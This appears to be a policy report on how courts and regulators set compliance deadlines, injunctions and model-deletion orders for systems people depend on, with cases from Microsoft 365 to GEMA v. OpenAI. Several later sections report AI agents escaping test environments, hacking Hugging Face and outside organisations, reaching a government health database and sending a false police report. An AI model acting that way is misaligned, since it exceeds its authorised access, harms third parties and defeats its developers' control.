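1. **An end date.** Idaho's settlement had only a goal, and nearly four years passed before the judge fixed a binding date. The court should base the date on a tested estimate of replacement time, which will be shorter if the agency planned its exit before any breach. The benefits office could lose permission to use the software on day 60, and before then could use it only for claims that staff cannot yet take.

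2. **Interim protection for the people harmed.** Robodebt had none, so hundreds of thousands of people paid debts they did not owe and waited years for refunds. Idaho's budget floor is a much better model. At the benefits office, a flag could lead to a request for another document but could not freeze a payment.

3. **No profit from the breach.** South Africa's court stated this principle in 2014 but left the money with the company, and it never defined a reasonable margin. By 2026, Majiedt thought it was too late to work one out. The order should say from the start which costs the supplier may recover, cover payments to related companies, and put any surplus in a separate account until the court decides who gets it. The supplier still needs enough money to keep the service going.

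4. **Milestones.** SASSA's 2015 plan had dates for each step, but once the court ended its supervision, nobody reported the missed ones to it. Ten months passed between the project manager's realisation and SASSA's application to the court. A useful milestone is one that an outsider can check. By day 30, for example, staff at the benefits office should be able to sort 7,000 claims a day with the software off.

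5. **An independent monitor.** In 2015 South Africa's court relied on the agency's word. The experts it appointed in 2017 could not make SASSA build a replacement, but they did show the court months in advance that something was wrong. Idaho had no special master until more than two years after the state missed its 2022 deadline. Since SASSA withheld information even from court-appointed experts, the monitor at the benefits office should have direct access to its records and run the tests herself.

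6. **A named consequence for missing the date.** When Idaho missed its first target, the settlement merely allowed the plaintiffs to ask for another. SASSA could expect an extension in 2018 because refusing one would have hurt recipients far more than officials. A threat to switch off an essential system is not very believable, so the consequence should fall on the institution that is late. The benefits office might owe a fixed sum to every wrongly flagged claimant for each week of delay, and after a month the court might put someone else in charge of the replacement. Money alone may not be enough. Idaho's budget floor probably made every year of delay more expensive for the state, and it still missed every date.

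## Regulators' compliance deadlines and why they are extended

A judge set Idaho's deadlines, but a regulator can set one itself, without a trial. It investigates, tells the company or agency what seems to be wrong, hears the reply and, if it finds a breach, issues a decision ordering a repair by a certain date. On that date, the regulator checks the evidence, then closes the case, allows more time, imposes a fine or orders a stop. The offender can appeal and ask a court to suspend the decision in the meantime.

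Dependence can affect each of these steps. A regulator may set a later date because people need the system, order a repair instead of a ban, or accept weak evidence of repair because it does not want to carry out its threat. Others can criticise a late date because it appears in the written decision, but a reluctance to enforce is much harder to see.

### Deadlines in the AI Act

Article 79 of the EU's AI Act gives a company at most 15 working days to deal with a system that presents a risk and breaks the Act. If the national authority then has to step in, it takes provisional measures and must notify the European Commission and the other member states. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the measures count as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's prohibitions.

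Article 79 makes no exception for systems that people depend on. The benefits office from earlier needs 60 days to replace its software, but the article allows only 15 working days, or three weeks. If an authority recalled the software then, staff could sort only 6,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day. The authority cannot lengthen the period, but it seems to have some choice about what to demand, because the article refers to "appropriate" corrective action and allows restrictions as well as recalls. For example, it could stop sales to new offices and let existing ones use the software only for claims that staff cannot reach. Dependence will therefore probably affect the choice of measure more than the deadline.

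The July 2026 amendments added a more flexible procedure for many of the most widely used systems. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office has the powers of a national authority, but it can also order a company to comply within a "reasonable period". The company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the office can make binding. If the company breaks those commitments or ignores an order, it can owe up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Companies can argue that a "reasonable period" should take account of people's dependence on a system, which they cannot do under a limit of 15 working days.

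Article 93, which covers general-purpose models, contains no time limit. Before the Commission requests any measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The rules also cover providers based outside Europe, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions.

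A provider can challenge such a measure in the EU courts, but the challenge does not automatically suspend it. The provider has to ask for a suspension and show that its case has some merit, that waiting for judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours delay. EU judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable harm, so the provider of a popular model would probably emphasize how the measure would affect the hospitals and businesses that use the model.

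### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers comes from security incidents during model testing, not from a product that people use every day. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

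Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

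By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act, so there is no compliance deadline yet.

The cases may never get that far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) explains that they raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this puts both incidents out of the Commission's reach, but people familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal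 research.

The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could be read to include a test in which an agent hacks a real company. But the Act seems to use that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for an agent that got out by accident. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so a company that was testing a model it already sold would have a weaker defence.

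If the Commission finds a breach, dependence may matter less than it first appears, because the suspected failures concern how the laboratories contain models during tests. The Commission could demand better containment without interrupting ChatGPT or Claude. A defect in the released models would be a much harder case, and the Commission has not yet had to decide one.

### Microsoft 365 at the European Commission

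Privacy regulators have more experience with software that people already depend on. One case concerned the European Commission's own use of Microsoft 365, a package of office programs and cloud services on which it runs much of its daily work. As with most commercial AI, the supplier runs the product remotely and can change it at any time, although Microsoft 365 is not an AI model.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In March 2020 it sent them 37 recommendations about Microsoft's products. A second investigation, opened in May 2021, ended in a decision on 8 March 2024. The EDPS (2024) found that the European Commission's contract with Microsoft did not make clear which personal data the company could collect or for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to determine which data went to which countries, or to prevent disclosures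 that EU law prohibits. The people affected included all Commission staff, staff of other EU bodies and outsiders whose data the Commission handled.

The EDPS gave the Commission nine months, until 9 December 2024, to repair these faults and suspend data flows to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subcontractors in countries that the EU has not recognised as giving adequate protection. The regulator gave two reasons for the delay in its press release, *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024). It did not want to compromise the Commission's ability to carry out its public tasks, and the Commission needed time to make the changes.

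The EDPS was more sceptical in its full decision. It noted that the Commission did not need Microsoft's cloud services to do its job, because it could run Microsoft software on its own computers, as the EDPS and many other EU institutions did. Microsoft objected that cloud customers receive security updates sooner. The EDPS replied that customers running the software themselves would lose hardly any time if they installed updates promptly. It also pointed out that the Commission had assessed transfers only to the United States, whose data protection the EU had since recognised as adequate. If the Commission believed that no data went to countries without such recognition, a ban on those transfers should affect it little.

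The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave the Commission nine months, although it thought the Commission had a workable fallback. An organisation of that size would still need time to move its work, but the decision doesn't estimate how much time or explain why nine months was the right figure. The EDPS could also have justified a shorter deadline, because the Commission had made no significant progress on several of the EDPS's main concerns since 2020. The EDPS treated this as an aggravating factor but imposed no fine.

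The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*. The deadline stayed in force, and the Commission submitted its compliance report on 6 December 2024, three days early. The regulator was satisfied only after seven more months, several meetings and further contract changes. In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, the letter ending the case, EDPS head Wiewiórowski (2025) concludes that the Commission was now "in control" of what happened when it used the service.

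The new contract specified the types of data processed and the purposes, required Microsoft and its subcontractors to follow written instructions, and listed the countries that could receive data. Microsoft had also finished a project to keep more of its European customers' data in Europe. The Commission offered the improved terms to other EU institutions that use the same contract, so the order may have helped many organisations.

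The closure was less strict than the original order in two ways. Wiewiórowski relied on measures that the Commission and Microsoft had "implemented or scheduled", so some of the fixes had yet to be made. Some data had also gone to countries without adequacy status after 9 December 2024, the deadline for stopping all such flows. The Commission documented that these transfers were small and occasional, and the EDPS resolved this part of the noncompliance by accepting a new legal justification, that an exception for important reasons of public interest could cover them.

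PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* criticises the closure on other grounds. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French permission. A contract that forbids such disclosures cannot cancel a US court order. The regulator, the EDPS, cautioned in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) that it had examined only certain provisions and had not confirmed that the Commission complied with the rest.

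### Google in Danish schools

In 2019 a parent in the Danish town of Helsingør complained about the Google accounts that children used at school. Pupils worked on Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, and used Google's Workspace programs. On 14 July 2022 Denmark's privacy regulator, Datatilsynet, banned the municipality from processing pupils' data with these products because it had not properly assessed the risks or secured data transfers abroad. The ban applied immediately, and Helsingør had until 3 August to wind down its use of the products and have the data deleted (Corrales Compagnucci, 2024, *Danish DPA Banned the Use of Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace*).

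The summer holidays softened the ban's effect at first. When school resumed, pupils could not use their laptops in class, according to *Chromebook-sagen*, a commentary by the lawyers Toxværd and Øhrgaard. Datatilsynet confirmed the ban on 18 August but suspended it on 8 September, saying that Helsingør had now identified where its use of Google's products had been unlawful or too risky. Other municipalities turned out to have the same problems. Datatilsynet did not give schools' dependence on Google as a reason for the suspension, but a ban that would soon have reached about half of Denmark's municipalities must have looked different from a ban in one town.

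The suspension came with conditions. Datatilsynet ordered Helsingør, and by late October 52 other municipalities, to do four things by 3 November 2022:

1. change the contract with Google so that it complied with data protection law;
2. map every flow of personal data and make clear when Google was using the data for its own purposes;
3. update their assessment of the risks to pupils; and
4. submit a dated plan for anything they could not make lawful in time.

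KL, the association of Danish municipalities, sent an answer on the day of the deadline. Datatilsynet extended the suspension while it reviewed the material and expected to finish by the end of the year. In December KL asked for time to improve its answer, and in March 2023 it asked again. KL sent the final version, with 32 annexes, on 30 June, two weeks after a reminder from Datatilsynet.

Datatilsynet issued a narrower order seven months later. In *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), it allowed schools to pass pupils' data to Google for providing the service and keeping it secure, but not for improving Google's own products, measuring their performance or developing new features. The municipalities could stop sending data for those purposes, persuade Google not to use it that way, or wait for parliament to pass a law that clearly allowed it. They had until 1 March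 2024 to choose and until 1 August to comply. Ignoring such an order can lead to a fine or up to six months in prison.

In the same decision, Datatilsynet rejected the argument that a supplier's market position or the usefulness of its product could excuse a breach, but it let the schools keep using the product while they worked to fix it.

In June 2024 Google promised KL that it would stop collecting and using the pupils' data for its own purposes. Datatilsynet accepted the solution, but DKNyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* reports that some work remained. Contracts needed to be clearer, and each municipality still had to switch off services that sent data to countries with inadequate protection. The regulator had also asked the EU's privacy authorities how closely schools must check Google's subcontractors.

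In January 2026, more than six years after the parent's complaint, Datatilsynet gave 51 municipalities "serious criticism", its term for a formal reprimand. Pupils had by then been using the products for years. According to Lov&Data's *Nytt om personvern* (2026), the regulator stressed that authorities must assess a product before buying it and may not start using it if they cannot find out what happens to the data.

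### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much earlier in a product's life. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

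On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, state a valid legal basis for training, and ask users their age. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have false information about themselves corrected or erased. It had until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. OpenAI made enough of these changes for the service to return on 28 April.

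Four weeks is very fast compared with the Danish case. The ban gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry, because each day it waited was another day without its Italian users, while a Danish municipality under a suspended ban lost nothing by waiting. The study of programmers during the ban, described earlier, suggests that dependence was also slight.

The Garante had asked OpenAI for changes it could make quickly, chiefly notices, forms and an age question. The ban secured those changes but left a harder problem unresolved, because the model had already learned from the disputed data and kept running. The Garante returned to that problem in December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it thought the company had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

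### TikTok's data transfers to China

A company can also get more time from a court if the regulator refuses to extend a deadline. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok for most of the EU because the company has its European base in Dublin. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data was as well protected there as in Europe. TikTok had six months to comply, or it would have to suspend data transfers to China.

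TikTok appealed, arguing that the decision gave too little weight to a large security programme it had started in 2023, and asked the Irish High Court to stay the orders. The court granted the stay, so the transfers could continue during the appeal.

Irish judges considering such a stay ask whether the appeal is arguable and whether granting or refusing the stay carries the greater risk of injustice. If TikTok reorganised its engineering teams and then won its appeal, it could hardly recover the cost from the regulator. If it carried on and then lost, nobody could retrieve data that staff in China had already seen. The company can usually estimate its loss in money, but users cannot. The Standing Rock tribes had similar trouble proving that an oil spill was likely.

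Unlike an extension, a stay protects the right to a meaningful appeal, and a court can grant one without asking whether the company is moving towards compliance. A judge can attach conditions, such as regular reports on who accesses the data or a ban on new kinds of transfer. Without conditions, a company that expects a long appeal has little reason to prepare for losing it.

### TikTok's sale in the United States

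TikTok got another year to operate in the United States even though it lost in court. A law signed in April 2024 gave its Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the US business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores could no longer distribute the app and other companies could no longer host it. Those that did faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or in theory $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million US users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

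The US law requiring TikTok's sale allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. No such agreements existed. TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised not to penalise the companies that kept it running. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended that order in April, June and September, and then once more to allow time to complete a deal. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the original deadline.

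The obstacle to enforcing the TikTok law was political, since few politicians wanted to be blamed for taking away an app that half the country used. Even Chuck Schumer, who had led the Senate when it passed the law, called for more time in the days before the deadline. No judge had found that users needed protection from a sudden shutdown. Some people earned their living on TikTok, but other apps offered short videos, so there was little dependence in this report's sense.

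Declining to enforce the law against TikTok lacked almost all the safeguards that make a court's or regulator's extension defensible. Nobody had to prove that a shutdown would do harm, and TikTok did not have to report progress or limit the data it collected in the meantime. Outsiders could not easily object, because it is hard to sue a government for declining to prosecute. The law's stated purpose was to protect national security, yet the supposed danger continued for a year with no interim protection.

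ByteDance eventually gave up control, and its share fell to just under the 20% that the law allows. But it licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which is meant to retrain it on US data. Critics doubt that this complies with the law's ban on cooperating with ByteDance over the algorithm. The law leaves that judgment to the president, who had already approved the arrangement.

### Which extensions led to compliance

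| Case | Users affected | Time allowed | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, European Commission | All Commission staff and many others | 9 months | 16 months until closure | New contract terms and fewer transfers; some measures still to come |
| Google, Danish schools | Pupils in 53 municipalities | 3 weeks at first; finally until August 2024 | About 2 years | Google gave up its own uses of pupils' data |
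| ChatGPT, Italy | Users in Italy | None, then until 30 April to meet most conditions | 4 weeks | Notices, objection forms and an age question; same model |
| TikTok, Ireland | Well over 100 million in Europe | 6 months | The court stayed the orders | The stay itself required no repair |
| TikTok, United States | About 170 million | 270 days | 21 months | New owners; algorithm under licence |

Extra time led to real changes in the Microsoft and Google cases. In both, the regulator had specified in writing what was wrong and what would count as fixing it, and the user of the product had to send evidence. The Danish case also shows how much an order's wording matters. The 2022 orders asked 53 municipalities to sort out their contracts and describe their data flows, and after eight months they had produced a long description. The 2024 order named the exact uses that had to end, and Google agreed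 to end them within five months. The earlier work was probably needed to write the later order. Datatilsynet observed, fairly, that the municipalities should have done that work before buying the laptops.

Neither regulator issued its order to the supplier, although only the supplier could make the crucial changes. A single town had little hope of persuading Google to redesign its service, but 53 municipalities negotiating together had more. The Commission also had more leverage with Microsoft, because it negotiates the contract for other EU institutions as well. A hospital that gets six months to repair an AI model it rents may spend them waiting for the provider to reply. The regulator could set one deadline for all the hospitals that use the model so that they can bargain together, or directly use any powers it has over the provider.

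Some of the delay came from the regulators. The EDPS took seven months to review the Commission's report, and Datatilsynet took seven months to review KL's final answer. Both cases were complicated, but during those months the unlawful use could continue without anyone asking for an extension. A regulator that sets a deadline for the offender should also plan how long its own review will take and decide which parts of the system must stay off until that review is finished.

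By their terms, the Irish stay and the first eight months of American non-enforcement only postponed compliance, and TikTok did not have to complete any step to keep either of them. Each new American date was also less credible than the one before, because app stores and investors had seen the last one pass without consequences. By September 2025, when a deal took shape, the government had announced four different dates on which enforcement might begin.

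## Injunctions, grace periods and model deletion

In the TikTok cases, governments set the deadlines. A private claimant, such as a patent owner or a songwriter, has to go to court. If she proves that a product violates her rights, the court can issue an injunction, which orders the company to stop, or it can let the company continue but require it to pay her. The people who rely on the product are usually not parties to the case.

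### The eBay test

A small company called MercExchange convinced a jury that eBay had infringed its patent on a way of selling goods online. At the time, US patent owners who won such cases got an injunction almost automatically, according to Patent Court's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C*. The justices unanimously ended that practice in the U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. v. Mercexchange, L.L.C* (2006). A patent owner who wants a permanent injunction must now show that:

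1. the infringement has caused it irreparable injury;
2. money would not compensate it adequately;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction; and
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

US courts have since applied the same test to copyright and many other disputes.

The third factor covers only hardship to the claimant and the defendant, so courts consider other people's reliance on a product under the fourth, the public interest. Suppose 300 hospitals use an AI scan reader that infringes a patent. The maker's lost sales would count under the third factor. Tumours that doctors would miss without the tool would count under the fourth, as would the benefit to the public of rewarding inventors. A judge who refuses the injunction can order the maker to pay a royalty on future use.

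Justice Kennedy worried in a separate opinion that when a patent covers only a small part of a product, the threat of a shutdown lets its owner demand far more than the invention is worth. AI training data raises the same problem. Suppose a photo archive would have licensed its pictures to an AI company for €1 million, but the company trained on them without asking. Training a replacement without the pictures would take six months and cost €40 million, and staying offline in the meantime would cost another €60 million.

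- If the court orders an immediate stop, the company would pay the archive up to €100 million to avoid it.
- If the court delays the injunction by six months, the company can retrain while the service runs, so the archive can demand at most €40 million.
- If the court awards only a royalty, the archive gets about €1 million. The next company then has little reason to ask permission, because it will pay the same price later, and only if someone catches it.

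A delay therefore protects users and removes the part of the claimant's bargaining power that comes from users' dependence. The company still has a strong reason to ask permission first.

### BlackBerry: a shutdown that never came

Research In Motion (RIM) sold BlackBerry phones and ran the email service behind them. NTP, a company that owned patents but sold no products, sued RIM in 2001 and won. By February 2006, shortly before the eBay ruling, Judge James Spencer was considering whether to shut the service down in the United States.

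The Justice Department intervened because federal agencies had up to 200,000 BlackBerry users, according to Fox News' *U.S. Jumps Into BlackBerry Patent Battle*. It gave the judge a list of 138 government bodies that relied on the network, including the CIA and the FBI (JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown* (2006)). A Federalist Society article on the hearing reports that the department wanted to protect about one million people, including state and local staff, contractors and private first responders. These figures don't measure how many BlackBerry users could have managed with a laptop and an ordinary phone.

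Out-Law's *BlackBerry users to get 30-day warning of shutdown* reports that NTP had already offered to exempt government workers and give everyone else 30 days' notice. US law protected federal use anyway, since a patent owner can sue the federal government for compensation but cannot stop it from using an invention. But RIM had no simple way to tell which of its customers worked for the government (Deeth Williams Wall's *BlackBerry® — An Essential Government Service*). Out-Law reported that the Justice Department asked for 90 days to compile a list.

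Spencer never ruled on the injunction. On 3 March 2006 RIM settled for $612.5 million, even though the patent office was re-examining NTP's patents and had issued decisions against them that NTP could still contest. Users kept their service, and RIM bore the whole cost. Ten weeks later, the eBay ruling made injunctions much harder to get for patent owners like NTP, which had no product of its own. RIM would probably have paid less if it had been able to wait.

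An exemption for essential users works only if the provider can identify them. In RIM's case, the difficulty of identifying them was an argument for keeping everyone connected. In June 2026, however, Anthropic cut off all customers from two models because it could not reliably exclude only foreign nationals. An AI provider that wants a court to spare hospitals should be able to identify their accounts.

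### Microsoft Word: existing users keep the feature

The Toronto company i4i sued Microsoft in 2007 over a feature of Word that let users edit documents with custom XML, a way of labelling parts of a text so that other programs can read them. In May 2009 a jury awarded i4i $200 million. In August the trial judge added $40 million and gave Microsoft 60 days to stop selling copies of Word with the feature.

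Microsoft said it would need at least five months to remove the feature (Directions on Microsoft, 2009). The appeals court relied on that estimate and gave Microsoft five months because nobody had offered competing evidence (FindLaw, 2009). A claimant who wants a shorter deadline should hire an engineer to challenge such estimates.

The appeal did not give Microsoft more time to prepare, however. In *I4I Ltd. Partnership v. Microsoft Corp* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit put the injunction on hold in September, so sales continued. But when the court ruled for i4i on 22 December, it counted the five months from the August order, so the sales ban took effect on 11 January 2010. Microsoft had 20 days left and had already been working on the change. A company that had waited for the outcome would have had only those 20 days to make it. The Irish court that stayed TikTok's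 orders could do the same by letting the six months for compliance run during the appeal.

The injunction also covered only people who bought or licensed Word after it took effect. Earlier customers could keep using the feature and getting technical support for it, according to Mondaq's *Permanent Injunction Against Microsoft Is Proper*. The judges thought this greatly reduced the harm to the public. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Affirms $240-Million Damage Award and Injunction* points out that a ban on all use could have caused havoc in business and government.

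Microsoft paid for the engineering work and paid about $290 million in total, according to *i4i Awarded $290 Million* (Puknys, 2010). New customers lost one feature. i4i received money but had to accept that millions of copies of its invention would stay in use.

This was in effect a withdrawal without a recall, and it worked partly because Word ran on customers' own computers. When a provider hosts an AI model, existing customers can keep using it only if the provider keeps running it. A court could still allow that for customers who signed up before a certain date. Removing the feature is harder to copy, because engineers can cut a feature out of Word much more easily than a set of photographs out of a trained model.

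### GEMA v. OpenAI: no time to adjust

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court had to decide whether ChatGPT's usefulness justified giving OpenAI more time to comply. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple questions. The court found that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright by copying the lyrics, and that the models themselves did too, because they had memorised the texts in a form that users could retrieve (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

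OpenAI argued that an injunction might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, and that this would be out of proportion to a dispute about a few lyrics. It pointed to the technology's value for education, science and the economy. It asked for at least six months to adjust if the court issued an injunction, because of the development work involved. It also asked to be allowed to pay compensation instead of stopping.

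The court refused all of this. It left open whether a defendant in a copyright case can ever object that an injunction is disproportionate, since the German copyright statute provides for that objection only against demands for destruction, recall or surrender of infringing copies. Even if the objection was available, OpenAI had not shown any hardship beyond what every injunction causes. Users' interests counted only indirectly, and users could switch to other companies' models that were licensed or did not infringe. OpenAI could also buy a licence itself.

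The court refused OpenAI's request for a six-month grace period. OpenAI said it needed that time to train a new model, but it had known about the infringement since at least GEMA's warning letter of 6 November 2024, more than a year before the judgment, and could have finished a new model by then. German law lets infringers pay compensation instead of stopping only if they acted neither intentionally nor negligently. OpenAI did not qualify, because researchers, including one who worked for its parent company, had shown in 2021 that its models memorised training texts.

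It seems right to count a company's time to comply from the warning letter, because otherwise the company could gain time by ignoring complaints. The court's point about substitutes is weaker. The court did not examine whether any rival model was free of protected lyrics, and other large models also learned from text collected across the internet. If courts reached the same conclusion about several of them, users would have far fewer alternatives.

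OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the music site laut.de. By then the Munich court had also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno, but that judgment was not final either. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice should clarify some of the legal questions.

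The models may be out of use before the appeal is decided. GEMA's evidence concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT three months after the judgment. The dispute will continue if newer models have memorised the same lyrics, but a court that sets deadlines for AI models should expect the provider to replace them anyway, often within a year or two.

### US orders to delete models

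The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than the Munich court by making companies destroy models. Its best-known orders came from settlements with three companies.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly telling them. By the time of the January 2021 settlement, which gave it ninety days to delete its models, it had closed the app. Its business continued under the name Paravision, which said its newest model did not use the pictures.

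WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC accused it of collecting their data without proper parental consent. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms built from it.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had stopped using the system about three years before the 2023 settlement, in which it accepted a five-year ban on such surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

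Deletion caused relatively little disruption in these cases because almost nobody depended on the models. Everalbum had a replacement, Rite Aid had managed without its system for years, and families could find other help with a child's diet. The companies also settled, so no judge had to weigh deletion against harm to users. Gravy Analytics, a location-data broker, settled too. The commission finalised that order in January 2025, requiring the company to delete old location records and products built from them. None of these orders is good evidence of what would happen if the FTC tried to make a company delete a model that thousands of businesses use.

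### Could a court delete a large model?

Deleting the provider's own copies is technically simple, but it may not end the use of what the model learned. Customers may have adapted the model, other people may have downloaded it, and developers may have trained new models on its answers. An order against the provider does not automatically bind any of them. The clause that required Rite Aid to notify other companies helps, but a notice does not legally bind the companies that receive it, and the provider may not know who has a copy.

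Deletion also cannot be undone if an appeal succeeds, whereas a provider can switch a model back on when a court lifts an injunction. It would be safer to stop new sales first, then end existing use, and delete the model only once the appeals are over. Until then, the provider could keep a sealed copy that nobody may run.

Immediate deletion of a large model with many users seems unrealistic unless a lawful successor is ready. Deletion at the end of a fixed replacement period is much more plausible, because providers replace their models regularly. The order should forbid the provider from training the successor on the same data or on the old model's answers, because otherwise the breach may carry over to the new model.

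Retraining without the disputed data is the most complete repair. OpenAI estimated that this took six months, and customers need more time to test the new model and, in medicine, perhaps to have it certified. Finding every copy of the data can also be hard, since a popular song, for example, appears on thousands of websites. Some researchers try to remove particular material from a trained model without retraining it, but others have often recovered the supposedly removed material.

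A filter that blocks certain answers is much faster to put in place than a retrained model. OpenAI could have used one to stop ChatGPT from printing the nine lyrics, but under the Munich court's reasoning the model would still have contained unlawful copies. A filter makes more sense as a condition for giving the provider more time to comply. It reduces the harm while the provider trains a replacement, and a court can check it by asking the model the same questions that exposed the breach.

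Licence fees let people keep using a system without disruption, and they suit claimants who mainly want money. GEMA has said it wants fees both for training and for what users do with the output. But a fee cannot repair every breach. WW could not have made its data collection lawful by paying children a royalty, and a customer whom Rite Aid's system wrongly identified as a thief needed the company to stop using it. A court should therefore ask what the claimant has lost before deciding that money is enough.

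### The November 2026 suit against frontier developers

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)).

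The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five unlawful practices of which the groups accuse the companies: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

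As private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups would have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice, so the groups may be able to meet it. They would then have to show that each practice is unlawful or unfair. Hacking is already a crime, but developing superintelligence is not, so their challenge to superintelligence development depends much more on the nuisance and unfairness arguments.

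The eBay test does not bind state courts, but a California judge will also consider whether harm is likely and whether money could compensate for it. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. try to prove both with the companies' own statements in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic has also told investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, which is a good argument that compensation would be inadequate.

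The Standing Rock tribes failed to get an injunction because a serious oil spill was too unlikely. Amodei's 25% risk estimate is far higher, but it was an opinion about AI in general, and the groups must connect the danger to what these companies are about to do. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone can easily sue before a disaster happens.

The groups have firmer evidence of smaller harms. They cite the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face, as well as two separate incidents in which an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could accept all this and still order only better containment. Other claimants have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants OpenAI to develop new models only under outside oversight, and eight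 states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

Dependence is a weak argument for the companies against a ban limited to more capable systems, because nobody relies on those systems yet and people could keep using the current ones. The companies would have to point to future benefits instead. The groups seeking the ban face the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, because control disrupts least at this stage but the worst harms are hardest to prove.

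California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI separately under the same law, has an easier route because a public prosecutor does not have to show that he lost money or property. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If he proves this, he can argue from a record of repeated incidents and rely much less on predictions.

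## Grandfathering: exempting systems already in use

A legislature can *grandfather* AI systems already on the market by exempting them from a new rule. This gives everyone with such a system relief in advance, similar to what a court gives one company at a time by delaying an injunction. Regulators cannot find a grandfathered system noncompliant with the new rule, even if it does exactly what the legislature wanted to stop and would be cheap to fix.

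### What Article 111 exempts

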